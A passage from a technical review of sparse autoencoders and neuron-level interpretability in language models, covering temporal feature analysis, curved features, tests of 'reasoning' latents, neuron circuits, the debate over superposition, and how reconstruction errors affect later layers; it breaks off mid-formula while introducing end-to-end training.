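A sparse autoencoder suits activations that are each a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, regardless of the token's position in the text. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions on language models. Some have also asked whether a learned dictionary is necessary, since the model's own neurons may be easier to interpret than they once seemed.

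### Activations at different points in a text

The usual loss treats tokens as interchangeable. To see whether they are, Lubana and colleagues recorded the activations of two pretrained language models on passages from the Pile, a large text collection. For comparison, they made an artificial version of the data whose statistics stay the same at every position.

The researchers first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary around a given point. If an activation is a sum of k features whose strengths vary independently, nearby activations fill k dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension roughly indicates how many features are active. Using activations from the same position in many passages, they found that the dimension rose steadily with position in both models but stayed nearly flat in the artificial data. Later tokens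 therefore seem to need more latents than earlier ones. TopK can't provide them because it allows the same number for every token. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can give later tokens more latents, although nothing in their priors favours this.

In the artificial data, the similarity between two activations depended only on how many tokens apart they were, but in the language models it also depended on where they were in the passage. Lubana and colleagues took up to 100 preceding activations, found their main directions with PCA, and projected the current activation onto them. The projection captured up to about 80 per cent of the variance. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, 100 random directions would capture about 4 per cent.

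The 80 per cent figure may overstate how much of the activations the preceding text determines. If nearly every activation had a large component along the same direction, that component would count as predictable from context even if it carried no information about the text. Even so, the independence assumption is clearly false for these models.

### Separating out what the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues built an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

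xₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ).

D is the dictionary both parts share, pₜ is the predictable code and nₜ is the novel code. A ReLU layer followed by an attention layer computes pₜ as a weighted average based on the earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current activation. The method subtracts Dpₜ from the activation and passes the remainder to an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder, which returns nₜ. The sparsity penalty applies only to nₜ, so pₜ can have many active latents. In a long recipe, for example, pₜ could keep encoding that the text is a recipe from token to token, while nₜ encodes that the current word is "butter". The method still assumes independence over time, but only for the new information.

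The researchers trained Temporal Feature Analysis and three standard autoencoders on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 79 per cent of the variance, the same as BatchTopK and one percentage point more than TopK. It reconstructs activations about as well as these two, but its codes look very different.

In one test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. Standard codes had little similarity either way, and clustering them mostly grouped tokens by word, such as every "and" in a story. The researchers also split the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing parts and measured how closely each code resembled each part, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow part and 0.18 on the fast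 part. The standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 on the slow part and 0.54 on the fast part.

They also tried sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Clustering the predictable codes gave the correct reading, while the standard codes gave the misleading one. Between 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions ("The sailors man the boat"), the similarities between the phrases' predictable codes hardly changed, while those between standard codes changed a lot.

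The method itself produces some of this contrast. A weighted average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the text is about, so it isn't surprising that the predictable code follows slow changes or varies little between versions of a sentence. The standard codes can't have lost much more information than the new ones, since they reconstruct the activations about as well. They probably still contain information about events, spread over latents that have little influence when whole codes are compared. The predictable part also accounts for less of the activations than the 80 per cent figure suggests. It made up 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction by length, but on its own it explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, while the novel part, which is an ordinary sparse code, explained about 65 per cent.

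In one test, the researchers did intervene on the model. They assigned common words like "apple" and "car" to the points of a small graph and gave Gemma-2-2B a random walk of 500 steps between them. The model learned to predict the allowed steps. The researchers then replaced the last token's representation with that of another point. Edits made with the predictable code shifted the predictions to that point's neighbours for four of the nine points, while edits made with the other codes never did. This modest success suggests that the model uses the slow structure and that standard codes make it hard to access.

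### Features that form curves

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one direction, and its strength is the distance along that direction. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, collects examples of features that don't fit this because they lie on curves. It credits Engels and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops. The value of a feature on a loop is an angle, which no single direction can represent. Other researchers have found smooth curves for years in history and for the number of characters in a line of text.

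Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). A sparse autoencoder with four latents, pointing along the positive and negative axes, can reconstruct every point on the circle, but most points need two active latents. With seven latents, one for each day, it can reconstruct each day with a single latent. Counting active latents therefore favours having one latent per day. So does the L1 penalty, which for Tuesday is 1.41 with the four latents (0.62 on one axis and 0.78 on the other) and 1 with its own latent.

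The code for Monday then has nothing in common with the code for Tuesday, or with the code for an unrelated word like "Paris". Only the dictionary directions preserve the order of the days: those for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and those for days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. Researchers could reconstruct the circle by comparing these directions, but they would first have to suspect that it exists.

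A sparse dictionary divides a continuous feature, such as the time of day, more arbitrarily. If the activations lie on a circle and 12 latents are spaced evenly around it, with one active per token, each latent covers an arc of 30 degrees, and the error at the edge of an arc is 26 per cent of the activation's length. With 36 latents, the error is 9 per cent. A larger dictionary therefore reconstructs the activations better by dividing the circle into smaller pieces.

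Goodfire gives an example from a real language model, in which words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve, from perfect rhymes such as "door" through "car" to poor ones such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder needed 23 latents to reconstruct the curve. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", tokens starting with "Mor", the word "Corporate" in titles, legal terms like "Petitioner", and descriptions of triangles. None of the 23 labels mentions rhyme. The overview says such latents "shatter" the curve into pieces that look unrelated.

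Goodfire's best evidence that a model uses the curved shape of its activations comes from a toy example. Goodfire trained a small model on pictures of a car in a valley to predict the next picture after a push to the left or right. Activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled or the car jumped somewhere else. The overview describes no comparable experiment on the rhyme curve, so later layers might ignore that curve.

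The model itself could also divide a curve into pieces. A ReLU neuron that receives a point on a circle as input is active on one arc and inactive on the rest, much like a latent. If the next layer processes the circle with such neurons, a dictionary of arcs could describe that layer's computation well, provided the dictionary's arcs match the neurons' arcs. Goodfire still considers sparse autoencoders valuable for breaking down a model at scale, and says curves can be reconstructed from their latents.

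### Behaviour spread over many directions

A model might also represent something through small contributions along hundreds of directions at once, which would contradict the assumption that few features are active. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, worked out what sparse coding would do in that case. They were concerned about the common practice of finding "reasoning features" by comparing latents on step-by-step solutions with latents on ordinary text, because step-by-step solutions contain many words like "wait" and "let" as well as reasoning.

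Their theorem uses an idealised activation,

h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is the direction of a verbal cue. The vector g stands for all the variation between different ways of writing out the same reasoning. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over k − 1 directions perpendicular to v₁ and to each other. The dictionary contains exactly these k directions, so without a sparsity penalty the reconstruction would be perfect. With squared error and an L1 weight of λ, the best code shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero.

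Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The cue's coefficient falls from 1.0 to 0.9, so 81 per cent of its squared length survives. If g covers 100 directions, its typical coefficient is 0.1, right at the threshold, and about 15 per cent survives. If g covers 900 directions, the typical coefficient is 0.033 and only about 0.04 per cent survives, although the reasoning part of the activation is on average as large as the cue. In general, the theorem says that the expected squared length that survives is at most

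b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

The theorem assumes rather than proves that reasoning is spread out in this way. If each passage of reasoning strongly activated a few directions of its own, a sparse code would keep them. Ma and colleagues accept that the setting is idealised and use it only to motivate their experiments.

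The researchers tested six open models in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The main ones were two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. For each combination, they picked the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. Then, for each latent, they inserted a few of the words or short phrases that activated it most strongly into the ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became significantly more active.

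That range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each latent by its strongest result from several ways of inserting words, which raises the numbers. In the 14 main combinations, between 23 and 66 per cent of the supposed reasoning latents still showed a large effect when a handful of words were inserted into text that contains no reasoning.

They gave Gemini 3 Pro the latents that had passed this test, or a sample of 20 where there were more. It guessed what each latent detected and tried to write counterexamples over up to ten rounds. A false positive was text without reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its maximum on the reasoning texts. A false negative was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but brought the latent below 5 per cent of that maximum. None of the 248 latents was judged a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 of these verdicts were high-confidence.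 Many latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

This is strong evidence against labelling these latents "reasoning", but the test is strict. A language model given ten attempts might fool a detector for almost any abstract concept, and the study did not check whether a latent known to be genuine would pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly, which their tests of single latents can't rule out.

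Steering with three of the latents reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 37.9 per cent to 33.3, 20.2 and 13.6 per cent. The paper describes the changes as minimal or negative, but 13.6 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. The intervention probably damaged the model's answers in general, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning either way.

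### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers learn dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too mixed to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Earlier studies had treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its "neurons". The layer produces this output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix, the down projection, and then adds it to the residual stream. The neurons' activations have natural coordinates, but the output, like the residual stream, does not.

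To compare the options, Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for the model's behaviour on a task. The task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example, and "is" after "The parent". The researchers measured the difference between the two verbs' scores. They then replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average value and checked that nearly all of the difference remained. They also replaced only the units in the circuit, which should remove nearly all of the difference.

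Testing every possible circuit is impossible, so units were ranked by an estimate of their effect. The first method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on "The parent" to its value on "The parents" and measures how quickly the score difference changes with the activation at each step. The unit's estimated effect is the average of these rates multiplied by the total change in activation. With this method, circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from coordinates of the MLP's output, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

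The second method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It needs one gradient calculation instead of ten, and it treats the model as linear around the current input by holding certain quantities fixed. For example, Llama's activation function is x·σ(x), where σ rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which overstates the output. RelP holds σ at 0.88, so the gradient is 0.88 and its product with the input equals the output. RelP also fixes the attention pattern and the scaling factor in the normalisation layers, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. With these rules, the ratings in each layer add up to the same total. The approximations affect only the ranking, since the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

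With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, counting a neuron separately at each token position. These results were about as good as those from the latents of autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. In questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons corresponded to individual steps, such as identifying the state. Changing those neurons could change the answer.

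Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the benchmark uses four sentence templates, so the result may not extend to more complicated behaviour. A small circuit also doesn't imply a low L0, because thousands of neurons that don't affect the choice between two verbs may still be active and matter for something else. But Arora and colleagues do remove one argument for learned dictionaries, that neurons can't give circuits this small. Neurons also reproduce the layer exactly, whereas an autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error that researchers have to include in the circuit as an extra unit.

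### The case against superposition

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped to introduce superposition as the explanation for mixed neurons, but now thinks it was wrong. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, describes how he and his colleagues examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its poles. They estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

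He explains most of the apparent mixing by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then, during training, comes to detect related things also. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. A commenter on an earlier Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, had similarly suggested that a direction might track a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise.

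Much of the essay's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image classifier. One of its famous neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. A car feature also seemed to spread over several dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had presented this as the network storing the car in superposition for later layers to read, but he now says no later neuron reads that combination.

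He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99 to 100 per cent were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, neurons in the small versions should have been the most likely to respond to unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than one type of car. This is probably his best argument, because it tests a prediction of the superposition hypothesis. But it concerns image models, and language models may have to fit in many more rare, unrelated features.

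The figures for language models are much more tentative. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that academics have urged caution because nobody has peer-reviewed the work. Cammarata also says the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations are included. Weak activations tend to add related meanings. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

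He applied the same approach to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the same model's neurons. Sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference, but better tools or a different standard could. The newsletter thezvi makes a similar point about comparing the 1.7 per cent with the 90 per cent for Qwen, which is a different model.

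Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed than many readers, calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*). He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look mixed. Hindustan Times reports his other concern, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could have a quite different role when another neuron is also active.

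The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the first objection is hard to settle. Cammarata counts it as having one job with an offshoot, but someone else could reasonably count two jobs. It is also easy to invent a connection between two things after seeing that a neuron responds to both. A better test than counting meanings is whether a description predicts what the neuron does in cases that the person or model writing it hadn't seen.

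### Follow-up studies

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only some of the MLP units. Research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. These predictions were right 95 per cent of the time. However, the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is fairly easy to tell from a random one.

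A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the language model worse, then put the predicted activations in its place. When the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73 per cent of the damage they judged recoverable. That's a good result for a short verbal description, and it doesn't depend on how anyone counts meanings. The researchers also grouped each neuron's uses by which other neurons drove it and which ones received its output. Most neurons had a single group or one that was far more important than the rest, though the researchers say some neurons really are polysemantic.

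*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks mainly at what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raised the score of the token "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of a Gospel (the Gospel of John). Under the usual method of reading the passages that activate it, this neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

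The example fits the complaint about neglecting later layers, here applied to neurons. Researchers called neurons polysemantic based on their inputs, and some of the apparent mixing of concepts disappears when they look at the neurons' effects on the rest of the model. However, the 1 per cent includes only neurons that contribute two concepts at once, so it excludes a neuron that contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another.

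Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons each token needs

Clean neurons wouldn't necessarily be sparse. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity by keeping only the strongest neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts, removing the weakest 92.2 per cent, the language model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They took this as evidence that neurons are functionally sparse.

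These numbers all came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than the same 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

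The post is a short, pseudonymous report, and its method is crude. It sets neurons to zero, which can do more harm than replacing them with their average values, and it keeps the strongest neurons, which aren't necessarily the most useful. Both choices would make the model look less sparse than it is. Even so, a fifth of all neurons is a lot more than "a few", and the mixture-of-experts model in the companion paper may be an unusually favourable case because its design excludes most neurons before the test begins.

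### From neurons to the residual stream

Most of this section's evidence about neurons concerns MLP layers, but many sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues attribute the neurons' advantage to the nonlinear function the network applies to each one. This explanation doesn't hold for the coordinates of the residual stream.

Neurons do provide a set of directions for the residual stream. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the MLP layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds up, researchers could describe much of the stream as a sum of known vectors with known coefficients, without learning a dictionary or assuming sparsity for that part. They would still need another way to describe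 the contributions of attention heads.

But there would still be superposition even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. Suppose a model has 30 layers with 12,000 neurons each and a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions. The neurons' 360,000 output vectors can't all be orthogonal in that space, so a later layer that reads one of them will pick up interference from others. If Cammarata's findings are right, they undermine mixed neurons as evidence for superposition, but they don't show that the residual stream has a separate dimension for everything it carries.

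The sum also wouldn't be sparse. If each token needs a fifth of the neurons, the stream at the end of this model contains 72,000 neuron contributions that matter, whereas a typical autoencoder has about 100 active latents. Many of those contributions may be nearly the same, so a much shorter description could exist, and a sparse autoencoder might find it. Replacing the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction would test whether that description keeps the information that later layers use.

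## What later layers lose when the sparse reconstruction replaces the activation

To find out what a reconstruction leaves out, researchers run the model up to the autoencoder's site, replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ at every token, and let the remaining layers continue. Then they compare the model's predictions with the ones it makes from the original activations. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Cunningham and colleagues saw perplexity rise from 25 to 40 in this test, which corresponds to a loss increase of ln(40/25), or 0.47.

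### Loss recovered and its baseline

It's hard to say whether 0.47 is a lot. Many researchers therefore report the "loss recovered", which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

(L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original).

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.3 with the reconstructions and 13 with zeros in their place. The loss recovered is then 9.7/10, or 97 per cent. But zeros are a very weak baseline. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 and score 22 per cent. A model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequency might have a loss of 7 and score 60 per cent. With this second model as the baseline, the same reconstruction scores 92.5 per cent.

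The baseline can also make an autoencoder look worse than it is. If removing one MLP layer raises the loss only from 3.0 to 3.1, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.03 scores 70 per cent, although it raises the loss by a tenth as much as the reconstruction in the first example. Scores from different sites are therefore not comparable.

Gao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The autoencoder recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros, but they put this figure in a footnote because even a poor reconstruction can score well on that measure. They preferred to measure how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute.

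These two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, the rise from 3.0 to 3.3 is equivalent to cutting compute by 85 per cent. The compute measure makes any small rise look dramatic, but it shows how much training the missing information was worth.

Variance explained, the other common score, also depends on a baseline, the total variance. An error of 1 leaves 10 per cent of the variance unexplained if the total is 10, and 1 per cent if it is 100. An informal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), reports that activation variance in middle layers grew with scale, which improved the score even though the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well.

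### The effects of single latents

Gao and colleagues also tested whether each latent has a narrow effect on the output. They worked with GPT-2 small, removing one active latent at a time at layer 8 and recording how every output score changed at that token and the following ones, 16 positions in all. If d is the list of these changes, the effective number of scores affected is

(|d₁| + |d₂| + …)² / (d₁² + d₂² + …).

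If 5 out of 100 scores change equally and the rest do not change, the measure is 5, or 5 per cent. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10 to 14 per cent of the scores, compared with 60 per cent for a coordinate of the residual stream and about 64 per cent for random changes.

The latents have much narrower effects than arbitrary coordinates. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an effect on 10 per cent of them still changes 5,000 tokens at each position. The effects became narrower when the autoencoder used more active latents per token, up to a point, whereas simple text patterns described the latents better when fewer were active.

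### Reconstruction errors and random errors

Wes Gurnee tested whether an autoencoder's errors do more harm than their size would suggest. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), he replaced GPT-2 small's activations with either reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. He measured the damage mainly by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the replacement. He preferred this to the loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it could stay the same even if a reconstruction changed the probabilities of all the other tokens.

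In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Giving the original activation the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so shrinkage wasn't the cause. A gap remained when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation, so errors building up across the text couldn't be the only cause. When he compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, some did about as much damage as the average random point and others did far more.

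Gurnee himself doubted the baseline. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the other 500, about half of a random error's squared length lies in the ignored dimensions. By the approximation ½eᵀGe from earlier, it would do half as much damage as an equally large error confined to the dimensions in use. To produce a ratio of 4.5 this way, the model would have to ignore about 78 per cent of the dimensions.

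A commenter suggested that reconstruction errors that do more harm than random ones could be a sign that the autoencoder had found the right directions. If later layers read many directions and filter out small amounts of noise on each, they would remove a random error, which is spread thinly over all of them, but let through an error along a few true feature directions. Gurnee thought the real story was more complicated, because on this account the reconstructions should always have been much worse than the random points, and many weren't.

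Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with better baselines. One baseline took the error's direction from the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Another used the difference between two real activations. Both put the error mostly in directions along which real activations vary. These errors did roughly as much damage as the autoencoder's, and the match was close at layer 6. At other layers, the autoencoder's errors sometimes did less damage and sometimes more.

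This explains most of the puzzle, but the error still does as much harm as ordinary variation of the same size. A method that accounted for what later layers use could push its errors into directions that matter less. But the better baselines did more damage than the uniformly random one, so GPT-2 is on average more sensitive in directions where its activations vary more, and squared error also favours those directions. The earlier example, in which variance and importance were opposed across directions A and B, therefore seems atypical.

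The evidence on the commenter's explanation is mixed. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along individual dictionary directions and found that all of them had more effect than uniformly random directions, but only some had more than the better baseline. Directions from sparser autoencoders had stronger effects, though the forum version of the study notes that these may lie closer to the directions of greatest variance. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* found that models responded more to single autoencoder directions than to mixtures of them, as expected if the directions are close to true features. The difference was smaller than for directions found by contrasting texts, but PCA and random directions showed no such difference. This result is more favorable to autoencoders than the LessWrong experiment described earlier, in which autoencoder directions behaved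 much like random ones.

Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, meaning that small changes to them barely affect the output. In a related experiment, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built whole activations by summing latents. They report in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that these sums lacked the plateaus, even after they had matched some of the statistics and geometry of real codes. Something about which latents occur together, or how strongly, affects the later layers and was missing from the synthetic activations.

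### The predictable part of the error

Gao and colleagues found that their curves of reconstruction error against dictionary size fitted much better with a constant added, which suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what this error consists of in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error x − x̂, and tested the map on held-out activations.

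The linear map from x predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. An autoencoder that always omits the same direction would produce this kind of error, since a linear map can recover the missing part from x. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but that didn't explain why the error was predictable. The squared size of the error was even more predictable, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variance explained, and large and small autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

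In the middle layers, wider autoencoders with the same L0 had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error, the part that the map couldn't predict. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear part contains features the autoencoder has yet to learn and that most of the nonlinear part is something else. They trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences are small given that the two kinds of error are supposed to be distinct.

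The team kept the dictionary fixed and chose the latents with an optimisation algorithm instead of the encoder. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear part. This suggests that nonlinear error could arise even if every feature is linear, because more features are active than the code can represent. If 100 features are active and the code has room for only the 60 strongest, the omitted 40 change from token to token, so no fixed linear map can predict them. The nonlinear error is therefore evidence against the usual levels of sparsity, but it doesn't show that the model has nonlinear features.

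The team also added each part of the error back into the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more than expected. If squared error were a very bad measure of importance, the effects of two such different parts would probably not have been so close to proportional.

### Preserving linear readouts

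In July 2026, Aniket Deshpande proposed a training loss that gives some weight to what a reader could extract from the reconstruction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let the rows of X be the activations for n tokens, and let y be a list of n target values, one per token. The best ridge predictions of y are K_X y, where

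K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method fits a second regression to the reconstructions X̂ and penalises the difference between the two sets of predictions, ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖², in addition to the usual squared error. In the language-model experiments the targets were random, so the method needed no labels.

In a simplified version without sparsity, dropping a direction with variance v adds v to the squared error but (v/(v + λ))² to the extra term. With λ = 1, the penalties for dropping the earlier directions A and B change from 100 and 1 to 0.98 and 0.25. The penalty for A is still larger, so random targets don't change the order in which the method keeps directions. The method would prefer B only if targets that depend on B were weighted about four times as heavily as those that depend on A. Someone who knows which readouts matter can supply such weights,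 and on artificial data this reduced the distortion of the chosen readouts by 25 per cent.

Deshpande trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small, and the two in each pair differed only in whether they used the extra term. Their squared errors were almost equal, but the autoencoders with the term distorted the readouts 10.6 to 11.4 per cent less. They clearly preserved about two thirds of random targets better, while the autoencoders without the term did better on about a tenth.

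But these readouts are refitted to each reconstruction, while the model's own layers have frozen weights. If an autoencoder rotated every activation by 90 degrees, new regressions would adjust and predict equally well, but the next layer would compute the wrong outputs. This is why Deshpande kept the squared error in the loss. Although the refitted readouts improved by 11 per cent, putting the reconstructions into the frozen model gave a KL divergence on ordinary text only 1 to 2.6 per cent lower than with the standard autoencoders. On the task of choosing which of two people receives an object, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower.

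### A wrong measure or an imperfect fit

Testing whether squared error is the wrong measure requires comparing the loss after substituting reconstructions with the same squared error and sparsity. A rise in loss after substitution isn't enough by itself. Whatever the measure, the loss would rise if 100 latents couldn't reconstruct the activation and stay the same if they could reconstruct it perfectly.

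Autoencoders with the same squared error can damage later computation by different amounts. Gao and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders raised GPT-2's loss less than other designs with the same squared error. Deshpande's pairs differed slightly on ordinary text, and the difference reversed on the names task. But Gao and colleagues also found that, within one design at a fixed L0, squared error closely predicted both the loss and the KL divergence as the dictionary grew. Together with the proportional repairs in Gemma, these results suggest that squared error is a decent guide to average damage but a poor one to damage to particular behaviours. Measuring how much damage a better objective could avoid would require autoencoders trained on the model's output.

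The test also can't show whether the latents are the right units, since the activation's own coordinates would get a perfect score.

### Error terms in circuits

Researchers who study circuits made of latents need the model to behave normally, so they usually avoid the loss that comes with substituting the reconstruction x̂ for the activation x. They add the error e = x − x̂ back as an extra unit, which restores the original activation exactly. They can then trace how much each latent and each error contributes to an answer.

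Suppose the score for "are" exceeds the score for "is" by 5, with labelled latents contributing 3 and the error 2. The error's share could come from one missing feature, or from several that together add 6 and subtract 4. The graph looks the same in both cases. Computing the error also requires the real activation on each new prompt, so a circuit that includes the error can't be used to predict what the model will do without running the model.

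Later layers can depend on the part of an activation that the sparse reconstruction leaves out. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes a circuit in Gemma-2 2B for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the error terms from the residual stream destroyed performance. Restoring a small group of latents in later layers repaired it, which suggests that the errors carried something the model needed to compute those latents. The researchers think it may be intermediate results that the model spreads over several layers. Alternatively, later layers may have failed simply because the reconstructions were unlike any activation they had received in training.

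Removing the error term from the method wouldn't stop circuits from varying between examples of the same task. Neurons reconstruct their layer exactly, yet their circuits vary too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that neurons recurring in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example. They report preliminary evidence that circuits of learned features have similar problems.

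## Methods that let later layers shape the decomposition

A better training objective might avoid some of the damage that sparse reconstructions do to a model's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output. Other methods use gradients to account for later layers, predict what a layer computes, or decompose the model's weights instead of its activations.

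### Training on the model's output

During training, Braun and colleagues put the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activation and let the remaining layers of the frozen model finish. They then minimised

KL(ŷ, y) + φ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

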